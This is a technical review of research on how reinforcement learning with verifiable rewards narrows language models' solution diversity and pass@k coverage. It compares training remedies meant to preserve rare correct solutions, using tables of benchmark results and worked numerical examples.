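| Inherited narrowing | Compare each model before and after reinforcement learning | The low variety is already present at the start and does not fall much further |
| Penalties on similar answers | Reinforce correct rollouts without penalising wrong ones | Most of the narrowing disappears, especially for methods whose failures resemble their successes |

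Several of these results could occur together, since the causes are compatible. Researchers would need to repeat the runs with several random seeds to separate a consistent preference from drift. They should also compare the runs at equal accuracy and with updates of similar size, because dropping problems or removing penalties alters how much training changes the model. In the group-size experiment by Plyusov and colleagues, a lower learning rate alone raised pass@256.

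## Does this narrowing mean that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model?

Narrowing alone does not show this, because a model can lose most of its rare solutions to a problem and still solve that problem every time. The claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens a base model means that training does not let the model solve problems that the base model could not solve even with many attempts. In most comparisons of open models, training made correct answers much more frequent but slightly reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. Researchers disagree about whether this is a limit of the method or of the way they have used it so far.

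### How the dispute began

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they used GRPO-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and of Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each pair of models received the same prompts, without worked examples, and the same sampling settings on six benchmarks. Smaller tests covered programming and problems that included images.

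The trained models did better with one or a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell as training went on. On AIME 2024, the base models also solved nearly every problem that their trained versions solved.

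Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample but does not add new ways of reasoning. By contrast, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because DeepSeek-R1's solutions contained reasoning that the base model lacked.

They also argued that the trained models' solutions already existed in the base model. Their evidence was perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text's tokens high probability on average. The trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the base model's own most typical responses. But they tested only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a single very unlikely token. If a 1,000-token solution opens with a token that the base model would choose once in a million attempts, that token raises the perplexity of the whole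 solution by only about 1.4%, even though the base model would almost never generate that solution.

### Is it really sharpening?

"Sharpening" can describe two operations that have opposite effects on hard problems. One multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. The other makes likely responses even more likely, whether or not they are correct, just as lowering the sampling temperature does.

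Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 3% of the time, one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, and each of 37 other wrong answers 1% of the time. Making correct responses ten times as likely relative to wrong ones raises the correct answer's probability to 24%. Squaring the original probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 instead lowers it to 0.25%, which reduces pass@64 from 86% to 15%.

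*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves that reweighting responses by reward, which preserves the relative probabilities of correct responses, cannot lower pass@k for any $k$. A real fall in pass@k is therefore evidence that training did something else.

Sharpening by likelihood doesn't fully describe the results either. If training had only lowered the model's effective temperature, raising the temperature should restore most of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. This test is imperfect, because a higher temperature adds randomness at every token, while training mainly changes a few decisions.

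### Can training reach solutions that the model never samples?

One reason to expect reinforcement learning to stay close to the base model is that GRPO can directly reinforce a solution only after sampling it. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, ten passes through the data with groups of eight give it 80 attempts and a 0.8% chance of producing at least one success to learn from.

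This is only a practical limit. A softmax gives every token some probability, so a base model could in principle write any solution. Wu and colleagues therefore define a model's "empirical support" as the set of questions on which at least one of a fixed number of attempts passes the checker. They compared eight trained models with their starting points, using between 256 and 16,384 attempts per question. The table shows five of these comparisons.

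| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses outnumbered gains in all eight comparisons. Some of these changes must be due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, there is almost a 50% chance that only one of two separate sets of 8,192 attempts will include a solution. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it does not explain why losses were more common every time.

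The ratio of losses to gains can still exaggerate the narrowing. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 3.6 times as many questions as it gained, but its starting model had solved three quarters of the questions, so there were more to lose than to gain. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 6.8% of the questions that the starting model had solved and gained 5.7% of the rest.

On a few tasks, the gains were large. One task asks the model to colour a graph of 20 points so that connected points have different colours. ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved 88% of these problems on the first attempt and all of them within eight attempts. The starting model solved none on the first attempt, 41% within 1,024 attempts and 90% within 4,096.

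Wu and colleagues suggest that such gains may come from combining partly reliable skills. If a solution needs three steps and the model gets each right 5% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 8,000 attempts, and pass@256 is 3%. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the solution succeeds 73% of the time. The model can then solve a problem it almost never solved before, just by getting better at steps it could already take. They also suggest a less interesting explanation, that training may teach the model to write its answer in the format the checker expects.

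### Which problems lose coverage?

Pass@256 depends mainly on problems that a model rarely solves, because it is already close to 100% on the rest.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, diagnoses falls in pass@k by sorting problems according to how often the base model solves them. The base model solves easy problems more than 60% of the time and borderline problems between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. Making the model more certain helps on easy problems, where its usual answer is right. On borderline problems, its usual answer is wrong and only repeated sampling can find a correct one.

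When the model solves a problem only around 1% of the time, most groups contain no correct attempt and produce no update, while training on other problems keeps changing the model's parameters. Those changes can make a rare correct answer disappear before training has reinforced it. This differs from a common correct solution displacing a rare one, because every correct solution to such a problem is rare.

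Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times on competition mathematics. Average pass@1 on the test problems rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. Pass@256 fell only from 69.1% to 68.3%, about the size of the typical variation between runs, but on borderline problems it fell by 39 points. The 39-point figure is doubtful because Zhou reports that training lost an average of 654 borderline problems but only 201 problems of all kinds, which is impossible if both counts cover the same set. The distinction between easy and borderline problems is still useful for predicting where to look for losses that don't show up in an average.

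An invented example shows why the head-tail gap and pass@k do not have to change together. Problem A is easy and problem B is borderline, and each has one common and one rare correct method. Two training runs start from the same model.

| | A: common, rare | B: common, rare | Gap on A, on B | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40%, 10% | 2%, 1% | 4, 2 | 26.5% | 93% |
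| Gap widens | 84%, 6% | 4%, 1% | 14, 4 | 47.5% | 98% |
| Gap stays constant | 72%, 18% | 0.4%, 0.2% | 4, 2 | 45.3% | 66% |

In the run where the gap widens, the split between methods becomes much more uneven on both problems, yet pass@64 rises because the model solves problem B more often. In the other run, the split stays exactly the same and no method disappears. The model would still have an 86% chance of using even the rare method for problem B at least once in 1,000 attempts. But pass@64 falls by 27 points because each method for B is only a fifth as likely as before.

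Frequency-dependent reinforcement can therefore be real in a model whose coverage grows, and a fall in coverage can have another cause.

### Longer training and larger groups

Some researchers think the early comparisons stopped training too soon. ProRL, a training recipe from 2025, continues reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It uses a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference model, so the penalty does not tie the model to its starting point. Its developers reported that long training led the model to new kinds of solution.

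However, Wu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ProRL, later found that ProRL models gained coverage on particular tasks, such as graph colouring, but overall lost coverage of more questions than they gained. A model can therefore gain abilities from long training and still lose some it had before.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, tried larger groups instead. They started from a 1.5B ProRL model whose scores had levelled off after 3,000 steps and compared continuing with 16 rollouts per problem against switching to 512.

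| Further training | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 rollouts per problem | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 rollouts per problem | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |

The larger groups produced better scores in slightly less time, so the plateau was not a fixed limit of reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues explain this with a theorem showing that, in a single update, solutions the model happens not to sample can reduce the total probability of correct answers, and that this risk shrinks as the group grows. However, the gains were only about one point, and the scores measure ordinary accuracy, not success with many attempts, so they do not establish that the model could solve problems it previously could not.

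Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile the two sides in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*. They propose that coverage shrinks at first, because training reinforces solutions the model already samples often. They suggest it may grow later, as those solutions approach their maximum probability and better but rarer ones start to become more likely.

Suppose a common method solves a problem in 80% of its attempts, a rare method always solves it, and guessing never does. At first, the model uses the common method 40% of the time, uses the rare one 1% of the time and guesses the rest. Both methods beat the average success rate of 33%, but the common method's logit rises 28 times as fast. Later, the model uses the common method 98.9% of the time, still uses the rare one 1% of the time and almost never guesses. The average success rate is now 80.1%, slightly above the common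 method's 80%, so the common method's logit falls while the rare method's rises.

The reversal requires the rare method to be better, because once guessing has disappeared, training no longer favours either of two equally good methods. The rare method must also keep enough probability through the first stage for the model to continue sampling it.

In some measurements, coverage changes in the opposite order, growing before it shrinks. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model for 300 steps with DAPO. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 rose from 70.0% to 73.3%, then ended at 66.7%, though these changes amount to only one or two of the 30 questions. On OlympiadBench, which has many more questions, pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7% with no lasting recovery. In the Countdown run described earlier, variety also rose before it fell. A second stage of growth might need much longer training, but these runs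 do not show one.

A 2026 reply combines reinforcement learning with a little outside help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each of three rounds had the same steps:

- They sampled each training problem up to 256 times to find those that the model could barely solve or just failed to solve.
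- A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, and the student model learned to imitate them.
- GRPO then trained the student on problems chosen to suit its current ability.

Average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose 9.8 points after training, but fell 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. This is good evidence that a procedure built around reinforcement learning can widen coverage, but not that reinforcement learning alone did so, because the teacher's solutions may have introduced the missing reasoning.

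### Do lucky guesses decide the comparison?

Pass@k scores only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it, so lucky guesses count, and the chance of getting at least one rises with $k$. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. A base model's lead at large $k$ might therefore arise partly because its wrong reasoning is more varied and so more likely to land on the right answer by chance.

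Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. An attempt counts only if both the chain of thought (CoT, the written reasoning before the answer) and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, using an 8B reasoning model to check each solution several times.

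The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k and sometimes overtook it. On the stricter measure, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The two models differed little on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model also found sound solutions within a few attempts. Training did not improve results on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect better reasoning. If sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning, it receives a positive advantage on average, even though the checker assesses only the answer. This favours sound reasoning over flawed reasoning, but it does not stop a common sound method from displacing a rare one.

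The result weakens the claim that base models can already solve everything that trained models can, but it does not refute the measurements behind that claim. Yue and colleagues had already read solutions by hand to check whether correct answers came from sound reasoning. Among grade-school problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it had answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On difficult AIME problems, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained one. Base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works.

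An AI judge also makes mistakes, and these matter more at large $k$, where accepting one flawed solution is enough to count a problem as solved. A judge that often rejected unusual or badly presented reasoning could instead understate what a base model can do. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's decisions on the hardest problems by hand and found it fairly reliable, but two sets of 30 AIME problems are a small basis for a general conclusion.

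### How far do the measurements reach?

Most of the evidence comes from open models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, and some comes from models with 14 and 32 billion. Most of the problems are in mathematics, and many training runs were short. Several "base" models had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the starting point for ProRL. ProRL's comparison therefore isolates the effect of the later reinforcement learning, but not on a model that had only been pretrained.

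These results do not establish a limit on what larger systems trained with reinforcement learning can do. In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades. This does not settle the dispute, because the proofs do not show whether the base models could have found them with enough attempts, or how much other training and search contributed.

"Enough attempts" also needs a limit because, as Yue and colleagues point out, even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Training that raises the probability of a proof from one in a billion to one in a hundred only moves probability towards something the base model could already write. But for someone limited to a thousand attempts, the model has gained a new ability.

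### When does lost variety matter?

Losing variety matters little when a user takes a single answer. The same is true when the lost solutions were alternatives for problems the model still solves reliably, unless the user wants to see different approaches. The gain in efficiency can be very large. In Wu and colleagues' tests on a set of dice probability problems, the ProRL model solved every problem within 32 attempts, while its starting model needed 8,192.

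The loss matters more when a program can make many attempts and recognise a correct one, for example with software tests or a proof checker. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the better model depended on the number of attempts. The ProRL model solved 28% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model. Both solved 30% within 128 attempts, but within 1,024 the starting model solved 40% and the ProRL model still 30%.

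Without a checker, extra attempts are less useful. A common substitute is to sample many answers and take the most frequent one, but this cannot pick out a correct answer that appears in only 1% of attempts. A more concentrated model may do better under this method if its most frequent answer is more often right.

Narrowing can also hinder further training, because reinforcement learning depends on successful attempts. In the invented example where the gap stays constant, success on problem B falls from 3% to 0.6%. The share of groups of eight attempts with at least one correct answer then falls from 22% to 5%, so a later training run would have far fewer chances to learn to solve the problem.

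## Which changes to training preserve rare correct solutions?

Giving rare correct solutions more credit tends to keep a model's answers varied and to raise pass@k at large $k$. However, several changes that do not favour rare solutions, such as lowering the learning rate, have similar benefits, so the success of a remedy does not by itself confirm the explanation that inspired it.

If frequency-dependent reinforcement is the main cause of narrowing, changing how training divides credit among a problem's correct solutions should help most. Changing the size of the updates or the influence of each problem should help less.

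### Sharing credit between solution forms

Cao and colleagues multiply the advantage of each correct rollout by a weight that falls with the size of its cluster:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{new}}=\hat A_i\,\frac{m\,|C_i|^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{j\ \text{correct}}|C_j|^{-\alpha}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of correct rollouts, $|C_i|$ is the number in the same cluster as rollout $i$, and $\alpha$ is a rarity exponent between 0 and 1. A cluster of $n$ rollouts receives total credit proportional to $n^{1-\alpha}$. The total credit for all correct rollouts stays the same, and wrong rollouts keep their usual penalties.

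The table applies this to the earlier group of eight rollouts, where four factored the quadratic, two used the formula, one completed the square and one failed.

| Rarity exponent | Factoring, total credit | Formula, total credit | Completing the square, total credit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 1.51 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 4 : 2 : 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 2 : 1.4 : 1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1 : 1 : 1 |

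When a group contains all three methods, equal credit raises their logits by the same amount in the logit model, so their probabilities stay in the ratio 4:2:1. But completing the square, with a probability of 12.5%, appears in only about 66% of groups of eight, while factoring appears in nearly all of them, so factoring still receives more credit over many groups. The rule can therefore slow the growth of the gap between the methods, but it does not close it.

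Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with keyword clusters, an exponent of 0.8 and 64 rollouts per problem. On 90 competition problems, their model reached a pass@256 of 52.2%, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with GRPO. It solved eight problems that the GRPO model missed, but missed four that the GRPO model solved. These results come from the most favourable of three random seeds. Averaged over budgets of up to 256 attempts, the gain in pass@k was 2.9 points with this seed and 1.9 and 0.6 points with the other two.

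The redistribution was also much weaker than the exponent alone would produce. A cluster's credit grew roughly as $n^{0.72}$ instead of $n^{0.2}$, because the method limits the weights and cancels the bonus for some single-rollout clusters. In separate runs, exponents of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 gave scores of 36.0, 36.2 and 35.3, compared with 32.6 for GRPO. The differences between exponents are smaller than the spread between seeds, so these runs don't show how strongly to favour rare clusters.

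Part of the gain comes from other sources. Random clusters produced about two fifths of it, as described earlier. The full method also raises the average advantage of correct rollouts, and removing this increase lowered the score from 36.2 to 35.1.

Hu and colleagues also give more weight to rare groups, using an AI judge to group rollouts by core idea. Cao and colleagues built a reduced version of this method, in which a 32B judge increased training time by 62%, compared with 6% for keywords. On the 90 competition problems, the judge-based model reached a pass@256 of 44.4%, below the 47.8% of ordinary GRPO. Combining the judge's groups with the weighting rule above matched GRPO's score. On 200 mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, both judge-based versions did better than the keyword version. Better grouping may therefore matter more on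 unfamiliar problems, where a fixed list of keywords is less suitable.

### Using likelihood to find rare solutions

A program can avoid grouping altogether by giving extra credit to correct rollouts that are improbable under the current policy. *Rewarding the Unlikely* does this by ranking the rollouts in a group from most to least likely and changing the reward to

$$R_i'=R_i\left(1-\beta_{\text{rank}}\,\frac{G-\text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

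with $\beta_{\text{rank}}=0.25$ and a rank of 0 for the most likely rollout. The most likely rollout earns 0.75 if it is correct, and the least likely earns nearly 1.

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation magnify this small change. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are correct and the wrong one is the least likely. The most likely correct rollout then gets an advantage of 0.04 and the least likely correct one gets 0.70, whereas both would get 0.38 without the change.

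If nearly every proof in a group is correct, a correct proof can receive a penalty. With 31 correct proofs in a group of 32, the mean reward is about 0.84, so a common correct proof that earns 0.75 has a negative advantage. This contradicts the paper's statement that correctness still determines the direction of each update. This penalty may explain why, with two optimisation passes per batch, training became more likely to reinforce rare proofs than common ones.

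| Training | Theorems solved, out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two passes per batch | 8,008 |
| Three passes per batch | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward, one pass | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two passes | 8,065 |

The unlikeliness reward also improved pass@N at large N but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. Extra passes alone produced most of the gain in theorems solved, but each one added about 70 seconds to a training step that otherwise took about 190. Training also became unstable with four passes. All the modified runs used a stronger KL penalty than the GRPO run.

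A larger experiment on about 11,000 theorems gave no clear advantage over DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which its developers trained with GRPO on their own data. On miniF2F, a standard set of formal problems, pass@128 was 50.6%, compared with 51.2% for the DeepSeek model. On the held-out theorems, it was 88.8% compared with 87.5%, a difference similar to the variation between trials.

Lochab and colleagues start from an objective that explicitly favours an even split:

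$$L=\log Z(x)-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,q)$$

Here $u$ gives every correct solution the same probability, $q$ is the policy's distribution over correct solutions, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the ordinary reward, this objective has a single best policy, which is always correct and produces every correct solution equally often. Lochab and colleagues also prove that spreading probability evenly over the correct solutions is the safest choice if an unknown set of them later stops working.

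In the logit model, a step on this objective changes the gap between two correct solutions by

$$\Delta\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=\eta\,(q_1-q_2)\,(1-\tau-Z)$$

With $\tau=0.2$, the value in the main experiments, the gap widens until accuracy reaches 80% and then narrows.

The training method built from this objective behaves differently. It keeps GRPO's total credit for correct rollouts and gives each of the $m$ correct rollouts the share

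$$w_i=\frac{1-\tau}{m}+\tau\,\frac{1/\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\sum_{j\ \text{correct}}1/\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)}$$

If these shares worked perfectly, they would slow the gap's growth by 20% but never reverse it. When every rollout is correct, the advantages are zero and training stops, however uneven the split is. So the theorem about a unique best policy doesn't apply to the method as implemented.

The shares also depend on the probability of the whole trace. A trace with a log-probability 10 lower than another's has an inverse probability about 22,000 times as large. As written, the formula therefore gives nearly all of the redistributed credit to the least likely correct rollout. With seven of eight rollouts correct, that one gets about 0.83 and the other six correct ones get about 0.30 each. The least likely rollout may use a rare method, but it may also just be long or oddly worded.

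On Qwen2.5-7B, average pass@64 over five benchmarks rose from 68.4% with GRPO to 73.2%, while pass@1 was almost unchanged, at 33.9% compared with 34.1%. The extra computation was negligible. However, more than four fifths of the increase came from solving six more problems on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have 30 problems each. Lochab and colleagues drew only 64 attempts per problem, so one lucky success was enough to count a problem as solved.

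On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, average pass@64 across four benchmarks rose from 81.9% with GRPO to 84.5% with $\tau=0.2$, but fell to 80.9% with a stronger penalty of $\tau=0.5$. Lochab and colleagues suggest that large weights on a few improbable rollouts make training noisy.

ReCo, from Park and colleagues, weights each rollout by

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G\,\bar\pi_i}$$

where $\bar\pi_i$ is the geometric mean of the rollout's token probabilities. It combines this with the token-level change described earlier. Average pass@64 rose from 65.8% to 68.9% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 69.0% to 72.6% on the 7B version. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it rose from 46.2% to 57.5%, but the untrained model scored 59.7%. At the end of training, 95% of the 7B model's openings were unique, compared with 66% for GRPO.

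ReCo clearly preserved variety, but it is a poor test of whether common solutions receive too much credit. In a group of eight, a predictable rollout with an average token probability of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.132, and a less predictable one at 0.90 gets 0.139. The two weights are nearly equal, and the relatively stronger KL penalty noted earlier could preserve variety by itself.

### Changing the weight of each problem

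Other remedies leave the relative credit of correct solutions to the same problem unchanged. Training for pass@k directly, as Chen, Qin and colleagues proposed in 2025, rewards a set of $k$ attempts if at least one is correct. The gradient of this objective is

$$\nabla_\theta\big[1-(1-Z)^k\big]=k\,(1-Z)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta Z$$

This points in the same direction as the gradient of ordinary accuracy, $\nabla_\theta Z$. On a single problem, small steps therefore take the model along the same path, with the same gap at any given accuracy. But the weight of each problem changes. With $k=8$, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time has a multiplier about 89 times as large as one it solves half the time. Training also slows down sooner on problems the model already solves, which limits how far common solutions can extend their lead.

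Plyusov and colleagues use a milder version of this idea called focal weighting. They multiply all the advantages in a group by

$$g=(1-\mu)^\gamma$$

where $\mu$ is the fraction of correct rollouts. With $\gamma=0.5$, which worked best in seven of nine settings, the multiplier is 0.94 when one of eight rollouts is correct and 0.35 when seven are. The four factoring rollouts in the earlier example still receive four times the total credit of completing the square.

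On Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight, focal weighting raised average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% and pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%. Plyusov and colleagues also added focal weighting to DAPO and CISPO and tried it on two other models. In these tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 3.9 points on mathematics and 4.1 on other tasks. With focal weighting, rare correct traces from the base model lost less probability, and GPT-5.1 rated the mathematical strategies as more varied on all four benchmarks it assessed.

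Focal weighting can help even when a problem has only one correct solution. In the mazes with one correct route, final pass@256 ranged from 75.9% to 96.5% across group sizes with focal weighting, compared with 67.3% to 76.9% for GRPO. At least there, the benefit must come from the balance between problems, the size of the updates or some other effect of training.

Smaller updates explain much of focal weighting's gain on mathematics. Focal weighting reduces advantages on average, and Plyusov and colleagues lowered the learning rate in their earlier control run to match that reduction. The control run achieved over 80% of the improvement on mathematics but only about a quarter of it on other tasks, so the balance between problems may matter more for abilities that training does not target.

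### Penalising errors more than rewarding success

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models only by penalising their wrong answers. The models received no credit for correct solutions, which still became more likely as errors became less likely. If excess credit for common solutions causes narrowing, removing that credit seems an obvious way to prevent it.

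Penalising wrong rollouts still raises the probability of common correct solutions more than that of rare ones. On a problem the model solves with probability $Z$, the average gradient of the log-probability is $\nabla_\theta Z/Z$ over correct rollouts and $-\nabla_\theta Z/(1-Z)$ over wrong ones. Leaving aside clipping and length, reinforcing successes and penalising errors therefore push the model in the same direction on average. Both raise a correct solution's logit in proportion to its current probability.

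Penalising only errors removes one source of random drift. If two correct methods are equally likely but one happens to appear more often in a group, ordinary GRPO gives that method more credit, which training only on errors avoids. A large benefit from this approach would suggest that the narrowing comes from chance variation or the effects of shared parameters rather than from the average difference in credit.

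A change in how much weight each problem gets is unlikely to explain the benefit. With large groups, penalties make up a fraction $Z$ of GRPO's average update on a problem, so keeping only the penalties gives relatively more weight to problems the model usually solves. Focal weighting gives those problems less weight. Both methods can raise pass@k, so the change in weight cannot explain both gains in the same way.

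Yu, Chen and colleagues tested a less extreme version by dividing the advantages of correct rollouts by ten. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this gave higher pass@k than GRPO on three mathematics benchmarks, and entropy rose during training. Multiplying those advantages by ten made entropy fall fastest and reduced pass@k on two of the benchmarks for $k$ above 16.

However, weakly reinforcing correct responses can make training unstable. If seven of eight rollouts are correct, dividing the correct rollouts' advantages by ten makes the group's advantages sum to −2.38 instead of zero. The logit of each unsampled response then rises by $2.38\,\eta$ times its probability, whether or not it is correct. Among unsampled responses, a likely wrong answer therefore gains more than a rare correct one. Yu, Chen and colleagues report that training can collapse late in a run when the model becomes overconfident in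 wrong answers and these displace correct ones.

Their remedy, A-GRAE, multiplies the advantages of correct rollouts by $\min(1,\omega/\alpha)$, where $\omega$ is the average reward in the current batch and $\alpha$ is now a fixed threshold. Correct answers therefore receive less credit early in training and full credit once $\omega$ reaches $\alpha$. A-GRAE also shifts weight from easy to hard problems as accuracy improves. The table compares A-GRAE with pass@k training and with a method from Zhu, Xia and colleagues that gives errors more weight than successes.

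| Training | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.1 | 46.7 | 63.4 | 96.3 |
| GRPO | 10.3 | 46.7 | 76.5 | 95.0 |
| More weight on errors | 10.6 | 56.7 | 76.6 | 96.7 |
| Pass@k training | 10.8 | 56.4 | 76.2 | 96.2 |
| GRPO with A-GRAE | 11.3 | 56.7 | 78.3 | 96.5 |

The three remedies reach nearly the same pass@256, although they change training in different ways. The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three of its 30 problems. Cao and colleagues, however, obtained slightly better results when they increased the average credit for correct rollouts, so the evidence does not consistently show that reducing this credit is better.

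### Rewarding variety or staying close to the original model

An entropy bonus adds $\tau_{\text{ent}}H$ to the expected reward, where $H$ is the entropy of the whole policy, so the model is rewarded for spreading its probability over more responses. The policy that maximises this objective makes all correct responses equally likely, but it also gives each wrong response $e^{-1/\tau_{\text{ent}}}$ times the probability of a correct one. The probability of a wrong answer therefore never quite reaches zero, however weak the bonus, although Lochab and colleagues state that a sufficiently weak bonus eliminates wrong answers.

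This is a serious problem because a language model can write vastly more wrong responses than correct ones. Even in a policy with three correct outputs and 17 wrong ones, a bonus of strength 0.2 leaves about 4% of the probability on wrong outputs, and a strength of 0.5 leaves 43%. The simulation by Lochab and colleagues showed the same trade-off, with more probability going to wrong outputs as the bonus grew.

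When every rollout in a group is correct, GRPO's advantages are zero, so only the entropy bonus affects the update, and it pushes the model away from answers it already gets right. Lochab and colleagues tested four bonus strengths on language models, and the best raised average pass@64 by only 0.2 points on one model. Correct solutions also had more equations in common than under GRPO. Plyusov and colleagues had more success, raising pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 69.5%.

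A KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point instead of spreading probability everywhere. It did better in the same comparison, raising pass@256 to 72.0% with almost no change in pass@1. This agrees with the theory that the best policy under the penalty keeps correct solutions in their original proportions. But staying close to the original model also protects its answers to unrelated problems, so the result does not show that competition between correct solutions caused the original loss.

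### Searching through changes to the model

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, replaced GRPO's update with a different search method. Evolution strategies create $N$ slightly altered copies of a model by adding random changes $\epsilon_i$ to its parameters. Each copy answers problems, and the program moves the model towards the changes that earned above-average rewards:

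$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{a}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $a$ is a step size and $z_i$ is the reward of copy $i$ minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation. The method does not calculate gradients for individual tokens.

Ba and colleagues compared GRPO with evolution strategies, using the same reward and matched computing budgets. Evolution strategies used 32 altered copies of the model, while GRPO sampled answers in groups of eight. They trained three instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. GRPO fell below the starting model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised both measures on average, but improved pass@1 less than GRPO did. The averages followed a similar pattern when they used a harder training set and a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

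The theoretical explanation is that different copies succeed on different problems. If one copy solves a problem 10% of the time and another 50%, one attempt from each has a 55% chance of producing at least one correct solution, compared with 51% for two attempts from a single model with the average success rate of 30%. However, users run the final model, not the whole population. Ba and colleagues prove that an update improves the final model's pass@k if a mixture that favours the better copies beats the starting model by a large enough margin and the final model's success rates stay close enough to the mixture's.

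This experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that the reward objective alone causes the difference. When the random changes are small, evolution strategies approximately follow the gradient of expected reward, so common correct solutions should still gain more than rare ones. Evolution strategies may have better pass@k because they raise accuracy less, or because the two methods differ in how they handle noise and how much weight they give each problem. Comparing the methods at equal pass@1 would help separate these explanations.

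Some of the extra coverage may not reflect reasoning. GPQA, one of the main examples, is a set of science questions with four answer options. Random guessing would find the correct option within 16 attempts about 99% of the time, so a model can score better at large $k$ just by varying its guesses.

### How do the remedies compare?

Plyusov and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, using groups of eight responses. Gai and colleagues' differential smoothing adjusts training based on each response's log-probability.

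| Training | Mathematics, pass@1 | Mathematics, pass@256 | Other tasks, pass@1 | Other tasks, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9 | 70.5 | 9.3 | 70.7 |
| GRPO | 37.3 | 64.1 | 17.1 | 55.9 |
| Lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 | 16.4 | 57.9 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 37.1 | 69.1 | 18.1 | 61.7 |
| Entropy bonus | 37.8 | 69.5 | 18.7 | 59.9 |
| Focal weighting | 38.6 | 70.3 | 19.2 | 63.3 |
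| KL penalty | 37.2 | 72.0 | 19.4 | 60.0 |
| Differential smoothing | 37.7 | 73.8 | 17.9 | 68.3 |

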